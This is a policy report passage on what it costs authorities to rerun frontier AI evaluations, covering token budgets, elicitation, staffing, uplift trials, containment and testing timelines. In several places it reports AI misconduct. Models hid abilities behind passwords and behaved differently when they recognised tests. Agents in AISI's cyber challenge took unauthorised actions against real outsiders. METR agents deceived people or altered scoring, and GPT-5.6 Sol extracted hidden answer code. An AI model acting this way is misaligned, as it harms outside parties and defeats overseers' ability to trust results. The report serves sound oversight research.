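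AISI is working on a more practical guide, the minimum informative budget, beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. AISI has not settled on a definition, but McFadyen and colleagues use a test that would serve a similar purpose. They compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, convert the difference to points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat the score as level if the result is below one point. If the invented model had scored 15% at one million tokens and 20% at two million, the result would be about 17 points, well above the one-point threshold. If the developer's transcripts record when each success came, an authority can calculate this from them and reject an inadequate budget without running any evaluations itself.

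A level curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because it may mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the agent hit a cap on steps or got stuck repeating itself. Results also differ between fields. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no levelling off in simulated network attacks. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget on its software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off for models from every release period it studied, but at larger budgets for newer models. An authority would therefore have to recheck its budget with each new generation of models.

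Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI, proposes choosing the budget at which the average cost of a success is lowest. With a smaller budget, too few attempts succeed, and with a larger one, most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal, but it could miss tasks that only a government would pay to solve.

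### Prompts, scaffolds and access

Tokens are the easiest part of elicitation to buy. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the rest as "part science, part craft" and cites research in which such techniques improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Some of this work depends on things only the developer has, and some depends mainly on time.

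| Part of elicitation | What the developer has to supply | What the authority's staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Wording that suits the model | Try variants and record the results |
| Scaffold and tools | The scaffold it used in testing or training | Build an alternative, then find and fix faults |
| Reduced safeguards | The version itself | Count the refusals that remain |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples) | The model's weights or a way to train it | Prepare examples and run the training |
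| Checks for test recognition | The model's full reasoning and access to its internals | Read transcripts and make tests more realistic |

Models whose weights are public are an exception, because the authority can fine-tune and inspect them without asking.

Even a small piece of developer knowledge can change a score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, for its mathematics tests. The prompt only told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. Z.ai had published the prompt, so in this case CAISI could get it for free.

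The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference in performance between METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. When METR resampled its results to see how much depended on chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5.

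Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in data from HAL, the leaderboard of agent tests. In some cases a scaffold designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. The same change of scaffold could also improve one model's results and worsen another's. These findings are compatible with METR's. METR gave each agent at least 8 million tokens, enough to make up for an inefficient scaffold, while Gundlach, Brown and colleagues took cost into account. An authority with a generous token budget can probably start with a simple scaffold, though METR tested only two models.

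A simple scaffold still takes staff time. METR's researcher looked for tasks on which the new tools had done unusually badly and read the transcripts from those tasks. Some of the failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained spaces or line breaks.

Safeguards can change a score more than anything else. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused in all 117 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without external safeguards such as filters. Only the developers could provide these versions. The models still had their refusal training, so these scores may also be too low.

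Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. *The Elicitation Game* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning brought out the ability in the models built to resist elicitation. A released model may never hide an ability as these models were trained to, but the experiment shows that a model can fail every prompt in a test and still have the ability.

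A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing the model's remarks about being tested raised the rate of hidden misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal every case of test recognition. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals and found unspoken signs of recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words.

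Apollo is right that outsiders can't run such experiments through an ordinary connection, though it tests models for deception and would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. But the o3 results concern misbehaviour and don't show how much recognising a test lowers a model's ability score. An authority that suspects deliberate underperformance could fine-tune the model on a few examples and see whether its score jumps. A large jump would suggest that the model had been holding back, though it could also mean that the model had learned something new.

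If staff keep changing prompts until a model does well on particular tasks, its score on those tasks will overstate how well it does on others of the same kind. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final score. Of the 50 tasks in the invented claim, that would leave 10 to 15, too few to compare the score reliably with the threshold. An authority doing its own elicitation therefore needs a separate set of practice tasks.

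### When two results disagree

Suppose a developer reports 70% on 71 cyber tasks, the number in AISI's suite, and an authority makes one attempt at each. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 71), or about 5.4 points. If the developer's score also came from one attempt per task, it has the same standard error, and the difference between the two independent scores has a standard error of √2 × 5.4, or about 7.7 points. By the usual 95% standard, the authority can rule out chance only if the scores differ by at least 1.96 times that amount, or about 15 points.

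This calculation assumes each run used its own random selection of tasks. In a rerun, both sides attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing the results task by task removes that shared variation.

For example, suppose the developer's run solves 50 of the 71 tasks and the authority's solves 42. The two runs have the same result on 61 tasks, and of the other ten, the developer's run solves nine and the authority's solves one. If the set-ups were equally good, each of those ten tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 2% of the time. The authority should conclude that the set-ups differ, even though the 11-point gap looks like chance by the 15-point rule.

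When the runs disagree on D of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly √D ÷ n. If results on the same task were unrelated, the runs would disagree on about 30 of the 71 tasks, and the gap needed would again be 15 points. With ten disagreements, it falls to about 9 points. With five attempts per task on each side, it is at most 7 points, because only the variation between attempts at the same task remains. NIST has tested a more general method on 22 models that estimates each task's difficulty along with each model's accuracy.

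Published margins of error can make disagreements look less meaningful than they are. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon for a 50% chance of success at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* criticizes such wide ranges. In a discussion of that critique, someone replying on METR's behalf explained that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. All the models face the same tasks, so differences between them are generally significant even when their ranges overlap.

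An authority that reruns seven separate tests and applies the 95% standard to each has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the developer reported everything accurately. It needs to set a stricter standard for each test or rerun any test that fails.

Once chance is ruled out, the cause can be sought in the tasks that only one side solved. If the authority's failures there are mostly unfinished attempts, its token budget was probably too small. If they are refusals, it may have the wrong version of the model. The two sides may also have tested different checkpoints of the same model, which alone could make their results disagree even if both reported accurately. AISI first tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

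### Whether an outsider can match the developer

Developers have advantages that an authority can't easily copy. They can train a model in the scaffold it will later use, which Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest may explain Claude's unusually good results in Claude Code. They also know what the training rewarded and which prompts work. Experienced outside evaluators still depend on that knowledge. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on what OpenAI said about the model's training, its expected abilities and how to elicit them. On this view, an authority will always get lower scores than a developer that tries its hardest, and its reruns will mostly give false reassurance.

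The objection is right about false comfort, but an authority can show that a model is above the danger threshold without matching the developer's elicitation. A score clearly above the threshold is enough, even from a basic scaffold, because better elicitation could only raise it. The developer's advantage also depends on its effort, and it has a reason not to look very hard for a higher score, since a low score on a danger test allows it to release its model. An authority with less knowledge but a larger token budget could well get the higher score.

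Much of the advantage is also easy to transfer, because prompts, scaffolds and settings are files that a developer can hand over even if its staff took months to perfect them. Apollo recommends giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This would let an authority repeat the developer's test without first learning how to design it.

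Parity doesn't help when the developer's own test was weak. The authority can then compare how the developer ran its danger tests with how it produced its advertised results. For example, a developer might use 50 million tokens per attempt and its best scaffold to show how well the model writes software, but two million tokens and a basic loop to show that it can't break into a network. The authority can require the developer to repeat the cyber test with the larger budget and the better scaffold.

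## Staff, laboratories and secure test facilities

Cheaper tokens do not reduce the other costs of reproducing an evaluation. Rerunning AISI's 71 cyber tasks takes roughly $15,100 of tokens. The same money would pay for about four weeks of one AISI specialist's time, and a rerun takes several specialists. An authority may also have to build tests, run studies with human participants and isolate the models it tests from outside systems.

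### The people a rerun needs

| Specialists | Their work in a rerun |
|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Get the developer's tasks and scaffold working on the authority's machines, run the attempts and fix faults |
| Cyber specialists | Check the simulated networks and judge whether each success was genuine |
| Biologists and chemists | Check the scoring rules and judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory |
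| Statisticians | Decide in advance how close the results must be, and separate real differences from chance |
| Security staff | Protect the developer's secrets, watch the agents and stop them if necessary |

AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert from September 2026, distinguishes two kinds of technical staff. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems and make sure they are fast, reliable and reproducible. Rerunning a developer's evaluation takes mostly engineers, because the developer has already designed the experiment. An authority that writes its own tests also needs scientists.

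A cyber specialist can't stand in for a virologist, so an authority needs a minimum team even in a year with few new models. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology. CAISI employs only US citizens. AISI can hire people of other nationalities, but they need security clearance before they start.

Recruitment is difficult. NIST has used a hiring rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates" to advertise a job testing biological AI models. But none of CAISSI's teams was hiring on 30 September 2026, so its staffing may be limited as much by the number of posts as by the shortage of candidates.

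### Pay and team size

Most of AISI's offers for the red-team posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000, much of it a technical allowance on top of the base salary. At the highest level the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, which suggests that AISI could not fill these posts at ordinary civil-service rates. In the United States, a February 2026 NIST advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* offered $121,785 to $197,200.

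Developers compete for the same people. There is no reliable public figure for developers' total pay to compare with these pay bands, because developers give staff shares as well as salaries and seldom disclose what the shares are worth.

A mid-level AISI specialist on £110,000 costs about £128,000 a year, including the employer's pension contribution. Leave, public holidays and training days leave about 44 working weeks, so each working week costs roughly £2,900. A team of 12 (for example, four engineers, two cyber specialists, a biologist, a chemist, a statistician, two security staff and a manager) would cost about £1.5 million a year before employer's taxes, offices and equipment. If the authority had to double everyone's pay to recruit them, the total would be just under £3 million. The team size is an assumption, not a published standard.

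Neither AISI nor METR appears to publish how many person-weeks it spends on evaluating a model. If rerunning the 71 cyber tasks took five people four weeks, their time would cost about £58,000, which is five times the cost of the tokens at $1.30 to the pound. Even if one person could do the work in five weeks, the staff time would still cost slightly more than the tokens. An authority with a standing team already pays for this time through salaries.

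### Building and replacing tests

An authority that wants its own tests will usually spend far more on building them than on running them. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virus lab work, cost an estimated $400,000 to build, according to METR (2026). That is about $1,240 per question. If a model writes 5,000 tokens per answer, one run costs about $40 at Claude Opus 4.6's list price for output, so building the test cost about as much as running it 10,000 times. LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million to build.

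Much of the work needs experts. AISI has domain experts write the marking criteria for its question-and-answer tests and then compares the AI grader's scores with those of human experts, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A simulated network takes more work because its designers have to set up the machines, give them security weaknesses and confirm that an agent can complete the attack by the intended route.

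Mistakes in designing evaluations are easy to make. In July 2026, faulty instructions in one of AISI's cyber challenges misled agents in some runs into believing that the only solutions lay outside the permitted task. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable, according to its *Incident Report*.

Timing human experts is another expense. RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that METR published in 2024, used 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts. At an assumed $100 an hour, those 568 hours would cost about $57,000, or $8,100 per task.

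The cost of timing human experts rises as models improve, because harder tests contain longer tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents can now recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. Timing five experts on one task that takes two working weeks would need 400 hours and cost $40,000 at $100 an hour. Fifty such tasks would cost $2 million. AISI avoids much of this expense by estimating the times for most of its cyber tasks.

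New tests also become less useful as models improve. Developers and authorities could once use biology questions to help rule out danger, because models did worse on them than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the questions can no longer help show that it is safe. METR notes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. Replacing a $400,000 test costs $400,000 a year if each version stays useful for a year, and $800,000 a year if each lasts only six months.

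Governments can share some of this expense. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. The Virology Capabilities Test is open to regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the test's development and has also funded a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which its *Latest from the FMF* describes. But an authority would still need some private tests that models can't have trained on, and would have to pay for those itself.

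### Studies with human participants

Models that outperform virologists on written questions may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

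The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, in a laboratory equipped to the second of four biosafety levels. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The five tasks used harmless materials and represented the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which group they came from.

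The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

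These results are evidence against very large benefits from mid-2025 models, at least for beginners like these, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit that could matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

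According to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, it cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. That sum would pay 12 CAISSI specialists for a year at the middle of the advertised salary range. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate the larger trial would cost nearly $8 million, but METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the actual cost would probably be much lower.

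### Why an authority can't repeat such a trial for each model

Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants could switch between models and received two of the new ones partway through, so the result doesn't apply to any single model. To test each model separately, an authority would need a different group of participants for each one, even if the groups shared a laboratory and a comparison group. It also couldn't reuse participants, because they would no longer be beginners after eight weeks of learning to grow cells.

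Comparison groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that participants can use a commercial model at home and that search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using them occasionally. Leaving out those four didn't change the conclusions, but more frequent AI use in a comparison group could hide a real benefit from AI.

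Computer-based studies are quicker and cheaper, and don't need a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better than both novices with only the internet and experts. Hong and colleagues' participants had models of the same generation but showed no clear improvement on the core laboratory work. An authority that ran only computer-based studies might therefore overestimate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

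Another way to save money is to study fewer people more closely. Romero-Severson and colleagues, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), conclude from a small trial that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. They argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Close observation can reveal where a model gives bad advice or where a beginner gets stuck. But an authority needs a yes-or-no answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a trial with a handful of participants can rarely provide one.

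METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model between trials. At the first trial's price, two a year would cost $3.8 million. METR considers finding staff, especially people who can organise such trials, a greater obstacle than money. The plan also depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which is impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

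An authority might also want to choose its own funders. Hong and colleagues received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit Sentinel Bio and a foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. This arrangement is reasonable for research, but a regulator checking the Forum's member companies would be more independent if it paid for the trial itself.

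Uplift studies do not yet have a settled official method. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance for them, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for advanced AI.) NIST says the consultation runs until 22 February 2027.

### Containing the models under test

Agents can do damage during a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in the most serious case a person outside AISI recognised what the agent was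 attempting and refused it.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability, as testers commonly did. The agents had therefore not broken out of a sealed environment. The faulty instructions in the challenge may have contributed, but some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were correct. AISI admits that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

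Developers have had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access.

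The safest response is to cut the internet connection, but this can change the test. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. If a developer's agents could do the same and an authority's cannot, a lower score in the rerun may reflect only the missing tools. The authority could put copies of approved tools on a closed network, which its engineers would have to build and maintain. AISI is instead adding detailed controls on what agents can reach, and staff will have to justify any internet access.

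Monitoring matters as much as isolation. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring raised the alert, because AISI had no system for monitoring evaluations as they ran. It is now introducing one that can flag or block an agent's actions immediately. OpenAI says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or an automated system must first notice the problem and give that order.

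Keeping one person on watch day and night takes between five and six employees, allowing for leave and a 37-hour week. At the mid-level AISI rate, that would cost about £690,000 a year. An authority could avoid most of this expense by running risky tests only when staff are present, or by having software stop the tests automatically. Limiting tests to staffed hours makes long ones slower, and automatic stopping depends on how good the software is. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught this almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. An authority therefore has a security reason, as well as a scientific one, to ask developers for a model's full written reasoning.

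NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include checking that monitors work, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before restarting after an incident. Much of this work needs people. After its own incident, AISI had to review all 122 runs, contact those affected and begin an audit of past evaluations. In autumn 2026, AISI was inviting interest from technical specialists in agent controls and forensics.

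The authority also has to keep intruders out, because it may hold unreleased models, a developer's trade secrets and instructions for defeating safeguards. AISI limits access to named groups of staff, uses code names for companies and for each round of pre-release testing, and hires experts to try to break into its systems. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the authority doesn't have to protect the weights, but it still needs secure computers and offices for everything else. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish what its secure facilities cost, so any estimate is a guess.

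### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents could reduce staff costs. METR found that they do well at engineering work that is easy to check, and much of the work in a rerun is of this kind. For example, an agent can adapt a developer's scaffold to the authority's computers, and an engineer can confirm that it works by reproducing a few known results. Agents can also read transcripts. AISI used automated scanning alongside expert review when it investigated its 122 runs.

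METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent. An authority needs both when it decides which attacks a test should represent, or whether a developer has chosen a test that its model was likely to fail. Agents can't replace the participants in an uplift study either.

Agents also need supervision. METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. An agent that reports a successful rerun may have altered the scoring, so an engineer has to check the result by some other means. Using a developer's model to judge that developer's tests also creates a conflict of interest. The authority could use a rival's model instead, but it would then have to keep the files on computers that the rival can't read.

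If engineering and reading transcripts take 12 of the 20 person-weeks in the rerun of AISI's cyber tasks, and agents can do three quarters of that work, the total would fall to 11 person-weeks. This would save about £26,000 at AISI's rates, before the cost of the agents' tokens and the extra checking.

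## How long testing takes before a release

More staff or AI agents can shorten parts of a rerun, but some steps can't start until others have finished. The earlier estimate for rerunning AISI's 71 cyber tasks was five people for four weeks, or 20 working days. The table divides that time among seven steps, and the days for each step are assumptions chosen to fit the four-week total.

| Step | Working days | What happens |
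|---|---|---|
| Receiving access | 1 | The developer opens a connection to the model and hands over its tasks, scaffold and settings |
| Setting up | 2–5 | Engineers get the tests working on the authority's computers |
| Trial runs | 6–7 | A few attempts expose faults in the set-up |
| Main runs | 8–12 | The model makes all 355 attempts |
| Reading transcripts | 9–13 | Staff look for cheating, refusals and unfinished attempts |
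| Settling disagreements | 14–17 | The authority and the developer look for the cause of any difference and repeat some attempts |
| Reporting | 18–20 | Staff write up the findings and the developer checks them for trade secrets |

These steps would take 24 days if done one after another. Reading transcripts while later attempts are running saves four days. The authority could save about four more by setting up in advance with an older model, if the developer hands over its tasks and scaffold early. Tests in other fields, such as biology, can run at the same time if the authority has separate teams for them.

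The authority can run the same tests in the same weeks as the developer, without waiting for the developer's results. Comparing scores only at the end also removes the temptation to adjust the set-up until they match. But the trial runs have to come before the main runs, because a fault in the scaffold could spoil all 355 attempts.

Skipping transcript review is risky, though it may look like the easiest step to cut when time is short. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon for a 50% chance of success was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number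 a robust measurement, but an authority that had only the scores would not have known there was a problem.

Company review of a report can also delay its publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before it was published. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. A regulator would need the right to publish its conclusion by a fixed date, even if it has to leave out some details.

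### Access periods on record

Developers publish a report called a system card with a new model, and it sometimes includes how long outsiders had to test the model. miclchen collected these statements and similar ones from evaluators in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table gives the main entries and adds one for Claude Mythos 5.1, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

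| Model | Evaluator | Time on record |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
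| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 working days |

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives the same dates for GPT-5.5 (2 to 9 April) in its own report. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Some entries measure how long the testers worked, and others measure how long they had access. For instance, METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks but first received a version of it four weeks before release.

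The EU's code of practice says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says substantially new systems often need that long. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long. In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said its longest continuous access for an outside evaluator was between three and five weeks, and xAI said its longest was more than five. Neither company named the evaluators.

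Short testing periods limit what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Infrastructure can also be an obstacle. In its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR screened 385 attempts for cheating, but for infrastructure reasons it couldn't run its own scaffold and OpenAI's on exactly the same tasks.

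METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 but ran only three tests. Its conclusion that the model probably couldn't automate AI research rested mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. This was closer to reviewing Anthropic's evidence than to rerunning its evaluations. In June, METR had said that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would need more time, more evaluations and more information, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

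In July 2026, some testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The published record doesn't show a clear decline, since METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and ten working days with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. But developers publish few testing periods, so the testers may be describing cases that never appeared in a system card. Testers can also do less in a week than they used to, because the tests have become longer.

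Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short because companies give testers access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with those companies, so they can't easily insist on more time. A regulator with legal powers could set a minimum testing period.

### How usage limits lengthen a test

Even a long testing period can be too short if the developer limits how fast testers can use the model. The testers who spoke to Axios often shared a single connection with others and quickly reached its limits. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers get, but still capped requests per minute or tokens per day. Z.ai reported no limits.

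The effect is easy to calculate:

**running time = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens allowed per minute**

Attempting each of 71 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 17.75 billion tokens. Most attempts end early, so the table also shows the time if the average attempt uses a quarter of its token budget. AISI's average cost of $10 per attempt implies roughly that fraction, since an attempt that uses its full budget would cost about $42. The last column again assumes full budgets, but with the tests running only eight hours a day, while staff are present to watch them.

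| Limit (tokens per minute) | Full budgets, day and night | A quarter of the budget, day and night | Full budgets, staffed hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30 hours | 7 hours | 4 working days |
| 1 million | 12 days | 3 days | 37 working days |
| 1 million, shared equally by three testers | 37 days | 9 days | 111 working days |

The 20-day schedule allows five working days for the main runs. Even if the tests also run through the nights and the weekend, finishing them in that time with full token budgets requires a rate limit of about 1.8 million tokens a minute. With a limit of 1 million, the schedule grows to 24 working days. The developer could shorten this by not counting cached tokens toward the limit, since they make up most of what an agent reads.

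A higher limit can't speed up a single attempt, because an agent has to finish one step before it starts the next. If a model writes 500,000 of the 50 million tokens at an assumed 75 tokens a second, the attempt takes almost two hours. An attempt with a billion-token budget would take about 37 hours if the model wrote the same share of the tokens at the same speed. This is still manageable if hundreds of attempts can run side by side, but repeating a failed attempt would take another day and a half.

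An authority should agree with the developer on a usage limit as well as the number of days of access. Otherwise, the developer could offer a month of access but too little capacity to run the test.

### The US government's 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a voluntary route for the US government to test some models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

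Thirty days contain about 22 working days, just enough for the 20-day schedule. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the framework. Unlike the FDA's system for reviewing drugs, the order sets no deadline for the government's conclusions. It also rules out any mandatory licence. The order applies only to cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

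The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, which may happen before public release. The government could therefore keep testing while the partners use the model, if the developer allows it.

An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the signed version "gets the balance right". Ninety days would have left time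 to repeat a weak test with a better scaffold, but would have been far too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

By early August the White House had completed the framework that the order called for. The Next Web reported that the framework is not classified but that the administration won't publish it. The cyber benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and the government shares them with developers "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the companies at a meeting about the framework on 4 August. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

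It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. Unless the government publishes the procedure, the public can't tell which models the government reviews, how much of the 30 days it gets or whether it reruns any of the developers' own tests.

Developers may also find it hard to refuse. Arnold & Porter point out that the order specifies no consequences for staying out, which leaves agencies free to create incentives for taking part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release schedules. The government also has stronger powers. Forlini reports that in June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before making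 them available again.

### When the model changes during testing

The 20-day schedule assumes that the model stays the same, but developers often keep improving a model until shortly before release. Apollo received a second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the one SecureBio had been told was representative of the launch version. METR, however, received the final checkpoint of the same model.

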